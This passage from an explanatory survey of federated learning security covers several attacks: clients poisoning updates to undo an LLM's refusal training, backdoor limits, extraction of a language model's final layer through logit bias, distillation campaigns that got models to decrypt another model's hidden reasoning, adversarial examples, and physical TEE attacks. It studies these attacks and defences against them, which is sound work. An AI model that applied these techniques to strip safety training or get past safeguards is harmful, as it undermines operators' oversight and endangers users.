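With ε = 1 and p₀ = 1%, one malicious client can raise the probability to at most 2.7%, and three can raise it to at most 20%. With five, the calculated limit is above 100%, so it no longer restricts the probability.

The Spanish Gboard model has a larger ε, but its noise allows a tighter calculation. The same reasoning limits one malicious phone to 15%, two to 59% and three to 93%. These limits hold for any attack, but they are useful only against a few clients. They do not show that three phones could plant a backdoor in Gboard. A real attack might need far more, and only testing could show how many.

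### Weakening the safety training of language models

Organisations can also use federated learning to teach a language model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) tested whether a few malicious participants could undo the refusal training. These participants trained on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. The examples came from a public safety dataset or were written by another language model.

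Unlike with a backdoor that has a secret trigger, an operator can look for this damage by sending the model harmful requests, but may miss it if they test only ordinary helpfulness.

The researchers trained Llama2-7B, a small open model from 2023, for 100 rounds. Three of the ten clients were malicious, and the server picked three clients per round. The table shows the results for attacks that used data written by another model. An automated judge rated the answers to harmful requests, and the helpfulness score is out of 10.

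| Training | Answers judged safe | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66% | 4.19 |
| Attack, plain average | 11% | 4.19 |
| Attack, Krum (the best of six robust rules on this test) | 17% | 4.14 |
| Attack, then repair with an existing dataset | 34% | 4.19 |
| Attack, then repair with examples from an outside model | 83% | 4.18 |
| Attack, then repair with examples from the attacked model itself | 73% | 3.89 |

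Ye and colleagues state that existing defences improved safety by at most four percentage points, but their results show slightly more on this test and up to 15 points on a simpler one that looks for set phrases. None of the defences came close to restoring safety. Training on harmful answers and training on helpful ones both teach a model to answer in detail without refusing, so the updates look alike. In a test with more varied clients, Krum gave two honest clients no weight.

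To repair the combined model, the server fine-tunes it on 1,000 examples before releasing it. Some examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and others pair ordinary requests with useful answers. The server does not need to identify the attackers. The repaired model could be safer than the unattacked one because the researchers started from a version of Llama2 without safety training, and the honest clients' data taught it only part of what it needed to be safe. The repair also worked with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious.

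The attackers in these tests did not try to make their changes survive the repair. In Fenaux and colleagues' later experiments on image models, fine-tuning alone failed to remove a backdoor that a single client in 20 had planted strongly enough. Language models may behave differently, but an operator who relies on this repair should test it against attackers who expect it. The repair examples must also cover the behaviour that the attackers changed. An operator can write harmful requests without knowing who attacked, but cannot deliberately include a trigger phrase that only the attackers know.

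## Can updates be both hidden and checked?

Krum, FLAME and most other filters against poisoning require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. The server therefore can't even scale down an oversized update, and it can't rely on clients to scale down their own, because a malicious client would skip that step.

Researchers have tried two ways to check updates while keeping them hidden. Clients can prove that a hidden update obeys a rule, or the server can examine updates inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is meant to prevent the server's operator from seeing them.

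### Proving that a hidden update is small

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) used such proofs to enforce norm bounding, which limits an update's length. They chose this rule because a client can prove it about its own update alone. Rules that compare clients' updates, such as Krum, would require all the clients to calculate together on hidden data, which takes far too much computation for large models.

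In RoFL, a client first commits to every entry of its update. A commitment hides a number but prevents the client from changing it later. For an entry w and a random mask r, the commitment is

$$C(w, r) = g^{w} h^{r}$$

where g and h are public values, chosen so that nobody can feasibly work backwards to w. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their entries:

$$C(w_1, r_1)\cdot C(w_2, r_2) = g^{w_1+w_2}\, h^{r_1+r_2}$$

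The server can multiply all the clients' commitments and, once it knows the total of the masks, recover the sum of the updates. Each client's proof refers to the same commitments that the server multiplies, so a client cannot prove something about one update and send another.

To prove that an entry is a whole number from 0 to 7, a client could commit to three binary digits, prove that each is 0 or 1, and prove that together they make up the entry. An entry of 5 has the digits 1, 0 and 1, but an entry of 9 would need a fourth digit. RoFL uses Bulletproofs, a compact proof system that can cover all the entries at once.

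Limiting the length of the whole update takes more work. The client also commits to the square of each entry and proves that the squares add up to less than the limit. But the arithmetic wraps around, so a large entry can appear to have a small square. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 96 before starting again, and the squares must add up to less than 25. An entry of 10 has a square of 100, which wraps around to 3 and passes. RoFL prevents this by also requiring a proof that each entry is small.

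The server still has to choose the limit. Honest updates usually shrink as training progresses, so a limit that suits the first rounds is too high later. Lycklama and colleagues asked clients to report the lengths of their updates, and they set the limit at 1.5 times the median length. The median stays reasonable even if almost half the clients lie, so clients don't have to prove their reports are true.

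### What an update within the limit can still do

A small update can still be malicious. Lycklama and colleagues tested limits on update size using handwritten digits, with 30 clients per round, and small photographs, with 40. A suitable limit stopped a single client from planting a backdoor by model replacement, even in three attacks designed with the limit in mind.

In another test, the same client attacked in every round. A backdoor that made the model read ordinary sevens as ones still worked less than 10% of the time. When the attacker targeted only sevens written in the European style, which were rare in the honest clients' data, the success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds. A backdoor that labelled Southwest Airlines planes as trucks took 500 rounds to reach 50%.

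These edge-case attacks exploit a model's need to memorise rare examples. The attacker can train on mislabelled examples and otherwise follow the protocol. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that no limit on update size can stop these attacks without also preventing the model from learning unusual data from honest participants.

They consider these attacks unlikely in a phone network, where an attacker would need to control more than 1% of the clients to take part often enough. Size proofs protect small groups of institutions much less well, because a malicious member can attack in every round.

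*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows a wider choice of rules. Clients can prove any property that depends only on their own update and public information. For instance, the server could publish an update calculated from public data, and each client could prove that its own update points in a similar direction.

The rule has to be public, so attackers can test their updates against it and adjust them until they pass. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also assume that honest updates always pass. If the rule wrongly excluded a hospital with unusual patients, the other members could not inspect its update to discover the mistake.

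### What the proofs cost

In EIFFeL, clients check each other's proofs. Each client splits its update and proof into secret shares and sends them to the others, who verify them together under the server's supervision. The shares contain enough redundancy to give the right result if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, training a digit classifier took 2.4 seconds per round. But every client receives a share of every other client's update, so traffic grows quickly with the number of clients.

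Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, reduced the traffic by having each client make one short commitment to its whole update instead of one per entry. The table gives their estimates of how much data each client must exchange if 5% of clients are malicious and 5% drop out. They extrapolated EIFFeL's larger figure and RoFL's smaller one from other results.

| System | 100 clients, 10,000 numbers per update | 1,000 clients, 262,144 numbers per update |
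|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31 KB | 705 KB |
| Secure aggregation without proofs | 45 KB | 1,030 KB |
| RoFL | Over 2 MB | Over 51 MB |
| EIFFeL | 94 MB | 240 GB |
| ACORN-detect | 47 KB | 1,032 KB |
| ACORN-robust | 365 KB | 1,350 KB |

ACORN nearly eliminates the extra traffic, but the proofs still take time to compute. For an update of about 260,000 numbers, a RoFL client needed two and a half minutes on a powerful machine and at least eight minutes on a weaker one. An ACORN client needed up to 80 seconds on a laptop for 250,000 numbers. At that rate, a model with five million weights would take about 27 minutes per round, which is a lot of computation for a phone. The proofs are better suited to small models or to federations that train only LoRA matrices.

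RoFL can save time with spot checks. The server waits until a client has committed to its update, then asks for proofs about randomly chosen entries. If at least 0.5% of the entries break the limit, checking about 3,700 entries leaves a one in 100 million chance of missing them all. For an image network with 273,000 weights, a round took 131 seconds with spot checks, compared with 21 seconds for secure aggregation alone and an estimated 37 minutes for full checks.

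However, if a single entry breaks the limit, this spot check has only about a 1.4% chance of finding it. Lycklama and colleagues think such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. But Bell and colleagues, discussing another system that checks a random sample, argue that an attacker can corrupt a model by changing one or a few entries by a large amount. Spot checks are also unsuitable for limits on the total length, because one unchecked entry can make the sum of squares wrap around.

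The server also needs a way to continue after it finds an invalid update. ACORN-detect can only stop the round, so one malicious client could halt training by sending an invalid update every round. EIFFeL and ACORN-robust remove the update and continue the round. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) reports that ACORN-robust needs 9 to 13 exchanges when there are 1,000 clients, and the server may have to wait for slow phones at each one.

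Armadillo needs three rounds of communication. Clients encrypt their updates with short keys, and the server adds up the encrypted updates. A committee of clients then helps the server recover the sum of the keys, which lets it decrypt only the sum of the updates. Adding up short keys takes much less computation than adding up long updates, and clients can prove with fairly little computation that they did their part correctly. In tests, Armadillo was up to 8.9 times faster than ACORN-robust, although each client did about 1.6 times as much computation.

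Adding these checks to secure aggregation may weaken the privacy guarantees that researchers can prove, so an operator can't assume that the original guarantee still applies in full. Armadillo and ACORN-robust guarantee privacy only against an honest-but-curious server. RoFL and ACORN-detect also claim to protect against a malicious server, but Ma and colleagues argue that nobody has proved this for the versions that check updates.

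### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. Clients encrypt their updates, and the server adds them up to get an encrypted sum. Someone other than the server has to hold the decryption key. The encryption does not check the updates, so a poisoned one enters the sum like any other. To catch poisoned updates, the clients would still need to supply proofs, or the server would have to run its filter on encrypted data, which takes more computation than adding it.

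*Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring* (Yüksel, 2026) reports how much computation this kind of encryption added when simulated hospitals trained a model on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The data came from a public set of 21,799 recordings from 18,869 patients. The encryption scheme, CKKS, suits model updates because it works with approximate decimal numbers.

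| How the data were divided | Accuracy | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital had different patients | 97.8% | 30% |
| Each hospital had different information about the same patients | 99.9% | 456% |
| Hospitals had different patients, and another client had ECG features for all of them | 98.2% | 58% |
| A similar mix, but the additional client also acted as the server and held the diagnoses | 97.1% | 1,200% |

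Encryption would lengthen a one-hour task to 78 minutes in the arrangement it slows least and to 13 hours in the one it slows most. Most federations described so far resemble the first arrangement, since their members hold the same kind of data about different people. The abstract of the journal article on these experiments, *Federated learning with homomorphic encryption for secure real time ECG anomaly detection* (2026), gives the added time as only 30% to 456%, leaving out the slowest arrangement.

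Yüksel presents the results as evidence that encryption preserves accuracy, but the differences in accuracy probably reflect how the data were divided. One encrypted arrangement scored higher than the 98.5% achieved by training on all the data in one place, and encryption cannot make a model more accurate. Comparing each arrangement with and without encryption would test the claim directly. The study also assumes an honest-but-curious server, and real hospitals would have less uniform data and slower networks than the simulated ones.

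### Google's confidential federated computation

A TEE avoids most of these costs because the program inside it can work on unencrypted data. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, set out Google's design. The version that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026 works as follows:

1. A phone requests an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in TEEs. The phone checks that a public log lists both the service's software and the access policy, which specifies the programs that may process the data.
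2. The phone encrypts its training examples, ties them to the policy and uploads them.
3. When training starts, a TEE on the server sends the key service an attestation. This signed statement contains fingerprints of the firmware, operating system and program that the TEE is running.
4. The key service compares the fingerprints with the policy and releases the decryption key only if they match. The TEE can then share the work with others, after checking their attestations too.
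5. The program trains the model with differential privacy, adding noise inside the TEE, and releases only the protected result.

A fingerprint identifies a program but does not show what the program does. Google therefore publishes the source code and uses reproducible builds, so anyone who compiles the code gets an identical program with the same fingerprint. The policy also contains the full text of the training program, so an expert can check, for example, that training stops if the privacy loss exceeds a stated maximum.

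The log makes a bad program visible but does not block it. If Google published a policy with too little noise, phones would still upload their data because the policy would be in the log. The protection therefore depends on outsiders reading the log and reporting problems.

The key service also records what each program has released. Otherwise, an operator could repeat a round 100 times with fresh noise and average the results, which would leave only a tenth of the noise. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may restart only from the state it saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. Restarting from an earlier state would make it release the round 200 model again with different noise.

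This design also protects a real phone even if every other participant is fake, because the program adds all the noise.

Because the program has access to individual contributions, it could also run filters such as Krum. The phones upload examples and the TEEs calculate the gradients, so a malicious phone can no longer send an arbitrary update. It can still upload false examples, which were enough to plant backdoors for rare inputs in Lycklama and colleagues' tests. Daly and colleagues do not report testing the system against poisoning. A filter that compares phones would also complicate the privacy guarantee, because one person's data could affect whether the program accepts someone else's.

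Another option is to put TEEs on the clients. Daly and colleagues mention OpenFL, an Intel system in which the server checks the code each client ran before accepting its update. This prevents clients from altering the training program, but again does not show that their data are genuine.

### Results from the keyboard

For Gboard, the system runs on AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which protect whole virtual machines. Phones no longer have to be available during training. The old system trained a Japanese model for 38 days and used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. The new one collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of it.

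The program can also schedule each phone's contributions to get more privacy from the same noise. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, it used each phone's data at most three times, compared with up to eight in the old system. It also spaced these uses further apart. The old system would have needed almost twice as much noise to provide the same privacy guarantee.

Google then compared an English model from the new system with the one in use, testing each on 3.5 million phones. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same. The privacy loss ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215, and training took three weeks instead of two months. By the formula for Gaussian noise, an attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate could have identified at most 12% of the phones used to train the old model and 5% of those used to train the new one.

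These are Google's own measurements. Daly and colleagues have only trained models with up to ten million parameters this way, and they expect much larger models to need graphics processors inside the protected environment. They also acknowledge that the operator can see which uploads each round uses, but not what those uploads contain.

### Physical attacks on TEEs

Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks from the threats their design covers, because these require great sophistication and have no known remedy. They also exclude processor flaws and side channels, such as patterns in timing or memory access that reveal something about the data.

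Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks published in October 2025, weakened the argument that physical attacks are too difficult to matter. In each, researchers with physical access to a server placed an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts what it stores in memory, but the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted result. By observing or replaying these results, the researchers could read protected data or defeat attestation. TEE.fail worked against both SEV-SNP and TDX, the technologies Google uses.

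WireTap and TEE.fail also recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can falsely claim that an approved program is running inside a TEE. If a key service accepted the claim, it would release the decryption key, and the phones could not detect this. None of the three attacks targeted Google's system, and none would work over the internet unless someone had first tampered with a machine.

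Intel and AMD responded that their TEEs are not designed to resist physical attacks. This is consistent with how they define the products, but it means the data centre's owner must keep attackers away from the machines. In federated learning, that owner may be the party the clients want protection from.

### Whom clients still have to trust

Eichner and colleagues argue that their design divides trust between the chip maker and everyone else who runs the system. Privacy fails only if the TEE has a weakness and someone on the operator's side exploits it. This is an improvement over an ordinary server. However, one company may write the software, operate it and own the data centre. The chip maker is then the only independent party, and the company has the physical access these attacks require.

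TEEs therefore protect clients well from outside hackers and from staff without physical access to the machines, but less well from a determined operator. They shift much of the trust from the operator to the chip maker, but clients must still trust whoever physically controls the hardware.

Clients also depend on the chip maker's security updates. Google's access policies specify the oldest firmware version a machine may run. If someone finds a flaw in that version, a patch protects only data whose policy requires the patched version. A machine with the old firmware may still be allowed to decrypt earlier uploads. The decryption keys expire after a set time, which limits the exposure, but Daly and colleagues say enforcement is only best-effort. Fixing weaknesses in how the processor encrypts memory may require new hardware instead of a patch.

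Cryptographic proofs avoid this dependence on the chip maker, but they are currently practical only for simple rules and fairly small updates. Eichner and colleagues suggest combining TEEs with secure multi-party computation, which splits data between several parties so that none of them sees all of it. An attacker who broke into one TEE would get only a share of the data. The parties would have to be independent, and ideally use chips from different makers, since the same intruder could break into two machines in the same data centre. Large operators may struggle to find a second company willing to run half their system. A group of hospitals might find this easier, because its members are already separate organisations with their own premises.

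## What follows from every participant holding a copy of the model

In ordinary federated learning, the server sends the model's weights to every client that trains, so each participant has a copy. A dishonest participant can search its copy for inputs that fool the model, which is called evasion. It can also keep the copy after leaving the federation and use or sell it.

### Finding inputs that fool the model

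An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. Suppose a bank's fraud detector multiplies three inputs by the weights (1, −2, 3), adds up the results and blocks the payment if the score is above zero. A payment with the inputs (1, 1, 0.4) scores 1 − 2 + 1.2 = 0.2, so the bank blocks it. To lower the score, a fraudster moves each input by 0.1 against the sign of its weight. The inputs become (0.9, 1.1, 0.3), the score becomes 0.9 − 2.2 + 0.9 = −0.4, and the payment goes through. The score has fallen by 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 0.6.

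The effect grows with the number of inputs. If a model has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 2 or −2, a fraudster who knows the signs of the weights can change the score by 2 by moving each input only 0.001. A fraudster who doesn't know the signs and moves each input up or down at random would typically change the score by about 0.06, because most of the movements would cancel out. Knowing the weights therefore makes movements of the same size about 30 times as effective.

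In a neural network, the worst direction differs from input to input, but anyone with the weights can calculate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x, instead of the weights θ, and moves every entry by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta; x, y)\big)$$

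Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps and usually finds stronger examples. An outsider who can only query the model could estimate the gradient by changing one input at a time. But a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has about 150,000 inputs, and the operator might notice that many queries, whereas a participant can do all its testing privately on its own copy.

Outsiders can also train their own model and make adversarial examples against it. These often work on the target too, because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights. If a second bank's detector has the weights (1.2, −1.5, 2.5), their signs match those of the first detector, and the fraudster's change lowers its score by 0.52. A participant's substitute is much better, because it is the model itself or a recent version of it. Retraining after a member leaves may therefore protect the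 others only partly, since the new model will probably resemble the old one. All the members also run the same model, so an input that fools one fools the rest.

Real attackers can rarely change every input. A fraudster who controls only the first of the three inputs can lower the score by 0.1, and the bank still blocks the payment.

### Training on adversarial examples

The usual defence is to include adversarial examples in the training data. The training then solves

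$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner part looks for the most harmful change δ that moves no input by more than ε, and the outer part adjusts the weights to withstand it. In a federation, each client makes adversarial examples from its own data, trains on them and sends the result to the server for averaging. *SAFE* (2026), a paper on brain–computer interfaces, uses FGSM because clients may have little computing power. FGSM needs one extra gradient per batch, while ten-step PGD needs ten. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) uses PGD and minimises a weighted sum of the losses on ordinary and adversarial examples, so the operator can choose how much ordinary accuracy to risk.

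*SafeLM* (2026) gives results for language tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two benchmarks, AdvGLUE and ANLI.

| Training | AdvGLUE, ordinary | AdvGLUE, adversarial | ANLI, ordinary | ANLI, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 87.3 | 63.7 | 62.1 | 41.3 |
| FedAvg with adversarial training | 85.1 | 74.2 | 61.8 | 52.4 |
| SafeLM's own method | 86.9 | 77.3 | 62.4 | 55.1 |

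Adversarial training raised accuracy on adversarial texts by 10 to 11 percentage points and lowered it on ordinary texts by 2.2 points or less. But the model still got about a quarter of the adversarial texts wrong on one benchmark and nearly half on the other.

These results are little evidence of how well a model would withstand an attacker who takes part in the federation. Both benchmarks are fixed collections of texts that fooled earlier models, so the tests did not involve searching the tested model's own weights for weaknesses, as a participant could. *Lorica* (2025) notes that most methods of this kind assume honest clients, although a malicious client can send updates that make the model less robust. A server that checks only ordinary accuracy could miss the loss of robustness.

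### Saving the model or extracting it

A participant can take the model by saving a file. In the drug companies' follow-on project, every partner is supposed to receive the finished model, so the risk is that one of them passes it on.

An outsider has to work from the model's answers, which is easy if the model is simple. Suppose the fraud detector includes an unknown constant in its score and returns the exact result. Setting all three inputs to zero reveals the constant, and setting one input at a time to 1 reveals each weight, so four queries are enough to copy the model. If the interface returns a probability p instead, ln(p / (1 − p)) converts it back to a score. Many clinical risk models are this simple, and an outsider could copy one with 50 variables in 51 queries if the interface accepted any input and didn't round its answers.

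Large neural networks are much harder to copy exactly. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted one layer from language models sold by OpenAI. They describe this as the first theft of precise information about a deployed language model.

The stolen layer is the last one, which converts the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the state has two numbers, a and b, the vocabulary has three tokens, and their scores are a, b and a + b. Different prompts might produce the scores (2, 1, 3), (4, −1, 3) and (1, 1, 2). The third score is always the sum of the other two, so the scores vary in only two independent directions, and an attacker can infer that the state has two numbers. The attacker can also work out how the tokens' weights relate to each other, but not the exact weights, because doubling every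 number in the state and halving every weight would give the same scores. A real model works the same way with thousands of dimensions, and an attacker needs slightly more prompts than there are dimensions.

OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens rather than these scores, and it let customers add a bias to any token's score. Suppose the most likely token has a score of 10 and another has 3. Adding a bias of 20 to the second token raises its score to 23 and brings it into the top five. Its log-probability is now 13 above the first token's, and subtracting the bias shows that its original score was 7 lower. The researchers repeated this across the vocabulary, four tokens per query.

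Extracting the full layer cost $4 for a model called ada and $12 for another called babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team spent $200 and $800 to find only the size of the internal state. They estimated that extracting the full layer from these versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it, to keep the weights secure. OpenAI had approved the experiments and confirmed the sizes.

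After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive. The paper suggests, for example, that providers stop customers from combining the bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding log-probabilities doesn't prevent the attack, since another version needs only the bias and the model's chosen token, though it took at least 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 for the best attack. Removing the bias would block all the published versions, but some customers have legitimate uses for it, such as restricting what the model can write.

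Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer. An outsider who wants a working copy of a large model therefore has to imitate its behaviour.

### Copying behaviour through queries

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In 2026, several laboratories accused competitors of distilling their models without permission. Almost all the figures on this alleged distillation come from the accusers, and outsiders cannot check them.

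In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claimed much larger numbers.

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
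|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable. DeepSeek's figure works out at about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average if Moonshot was active throughout its three months.

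Anthropic says the companies mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the intermediate steps it takes before answering, because a student model learns more from these than from answers alone. Providers often hide this reasoning or show only a summary. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes how attackers tried to get around this at OpenAI. OpenAI's interface gives customers the reasoning as an encrypted block, which they send back with the next request. The attackers took a block from one conversation, sent it to a model in another conversation, and asked that model to decrypt it. OpenAI counted 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users on two days in July, but did not say how many succeeded.

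Independent researchers tested a similar method against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that month and got weaker models to write out the hidden reasoning of stronger ones. This confirms that the weakness existed, but doesn't show who exploited it or how much their models gained. Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that China has publicly rejected the American claims. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also used its February findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

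The laboratories report large improvements in their defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of harvested data by about 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim of a false-positive rate below 0.1%, or fewer than 1,000 wrongly blocked requests per million legitimate ones.

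Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that these results come from internal evaluations, and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block, so legitimate customers bear some of the cost.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks on reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* adds that the rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. If each request independently had a 0.2% chance of success, a campaign of 16,000 requests would still succeed about 32 times.

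Better filters also do nothing about conversations that somebody has already recorded. Anthropic claims that another company, SenseTime, bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's exchanges with Claude.

### Protecting a model that clients have to use

The laboratories can limit queries, ban accounts and hide reasoning because customers never receive the weights. A participant in ordinary federated learning can query its own copy without limit, so a federation needs other protections.

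| Protection | What it prevents | What it only detects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Nothing | A copy that the owner can find and test | Further training may remove it |
| Ownership test without a watermark | Nothing | A copy that the owner can find and test | Privacy noise weakens the evidence |
| Model split between client and server | Clients reading the server's layers | – | The server sees intermediate values |
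| Homomorphically encrypted weights | Clients reading the weights | – | Very heavy computation |
| TEE on the client | The client's other software reading the weights | Altered software, through attestation | The client has the hardware |
| Contract | Nothing directly, though it may deter | – | Needs known members and evidence |

Watermarks are often harmless backdoors. The server might choose random labels for 100 abstract pictures and train the model to give those labels. An unrelated model with ten classes would match about ten of them by chance, so a suspect model that matches 80 is almost certainly a copy. The server can add the watermark to the combined model after each round, without seeing any individual update.

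If every client receives the same watermark, it can show that a model came from the federation but not who leaked it. Marking each client's copy differently could help identify the leaker, but during training it would conflict with the check that all clients received the same model. The server could mark only the final copies, but a client could then leak an earlier version.

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues tested watermarks for image classifiers in *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* (2021). Their attacks altered a stolen model or trained a replacement from its answers, and no scheme was robust to all of them. Fine-tuning can erase a watermark for the same reason that it can erase a weakly planted backdoor. Participants are well placed to try this because they have suitable training data.

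An owner can also test for ownership without a watermark by checking whether a suspect model is unusually confident on the original training records. This is membership inference used for a different purpose. Differential privacy weakens this evidence because it limits how much the model depends on each record.

**Splitting the model** means that no client holds a complete copy. The client runs the first layers on its data and sends the results to the server, which runs the rest. The client therefore needs a connection to the server for every prediction, and the results it sends can reveal its data. If the first layer turns three inputs into three weighted sums, a server that knows the weights can usually solve the three equations and recover the inputs. A client with enough labelled data could also train its own replacement for the missing layers.

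Encrypting the stored weights protects them from someone who steals the disk, but the client has to decrypt them to run the model. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting the client run the model with weights it cannot read. This takes far more computation than adding encrypted updates, because every layer requires multiplications and other operations on encrypted numbers.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) on the client can decrypt the weights where the client's other software cannot read them. But a participant who wants to steal the model owns the machine and can take as long as necessary to attack it physically, and chip makers do not claim that their TEEs can withstand such attacks.

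Contracts work better among a few hospitals or companies than among millions of phone users. An agreement can forbid members from sharing the model and require them to delete it when they leave, but the other members cannot verify that someone who left kept no copy. Terms of service are an even weaker deterrent when users hide their identity, as Anthropic says the operators of fraudulent accounts did.

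Even if clients cannot read the weights, they still need the model's predictions. A hospital that runs the model on every patient collects a large set of records and predictions, which it could use to train a copy. A query limit strict enough to prevent this might also stop the hospital from using the model for its patients.

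## How long published defences have lasted

Most of the published defences that researchers have re-tested were much weaker than claimed. Researchers often found this within months, usually by using an adaptive attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define this as an attack built after the defence is fully specified, by someone who uses everything known about it and is bound only by the stated limits on the attacker's power.

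The fraud detector with the weights (1, −2, 3) blocks payments that score above zero. Suppose the bank now rounds every input to one decimal place before scoring it. A tiny change to an input no longer changes the score, so the gradient is zero and the fast gradient sign method can't find which way to change the input. A bank that tested only this old attack would think the detector was secure. But a fraudster who knows about the rounding can use the gradient of the unrounded score to change (1, 1, 0.4) to (0.9, 1.1, 0.3), as before. Rounding doesn't change these numbers, so the payment still goes through.

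### Two audits of defences against evasion

Athalye and colleagues called this weakness obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all said to protect image classifiers from attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. They published their results in February, before the conference took place.

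Some of the defences changed each image at random. One resized and padded it, and its designers had said that a stronger attack, which accounted for many more of the possible sizes and paddings, was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over the random choices, and the classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 32.8% to zero.

The two defences whose claims held up both used adversarial training. The better known one classified only 47% of small photographs correctly under attack, but this was not much less than its designers had claimed. Adding an obfuscating defence to adversarial training could make a model less accurate under attack. One such combination was claimed to be 80% accurate but was only 30% accurate, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. It did worse because the model had been trained against an attack that was too weak.

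By 2020, the designers of nearly all new defences were testing them against adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all 13 defences they took from three leading conferences. Many of the designers had reused an attack adapted to a different defence. Others had the attack maximise a quantity that had little to do with fooling the model. The successful attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. No single attack would have worked on all 13 defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this kind of test.

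Across both audits, attackers at least partly defeated 20 of 22 defences. Researchers picked 13 of the defences to illustrate different ideas, so those 13 are not a random sample. All 22 were designed to stop altered inputs rather than data leaks. In 2025, researchers re-tested published defences for language models and got past most of them too.

Using several defences at once does not necessarily help. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked two kinds of combined defence and found that neither was much stronger than its parts. Fenaux and colleagues' filter and fine-tuning did work better together, probably because they fail against attacks of different strengths.

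### InstaHide

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed InstaHide, a way to disguise private images so that several parties, such as hospitals, could train a model on them together. They reported only a minor loss of accuracy. A client could train on the disguised images itself, as in ordinary federated learning, or send them to the server.

To disguise an image, the client mixes it with several others and then flips the sign of each pixel at random:

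$$\tilde{x} = \sigma \circ (\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2 + \dots + \lambda_k x_k)$$

Here x₁ is the private image, the λs are random weights that add up to 1, σ is a list of random plus and minus signs, and ∘ means multiplying pixel by pixel. With k = 4, the client might use two private images and two from a large public collection. The client makes new random choices for each image on each pass through the data.

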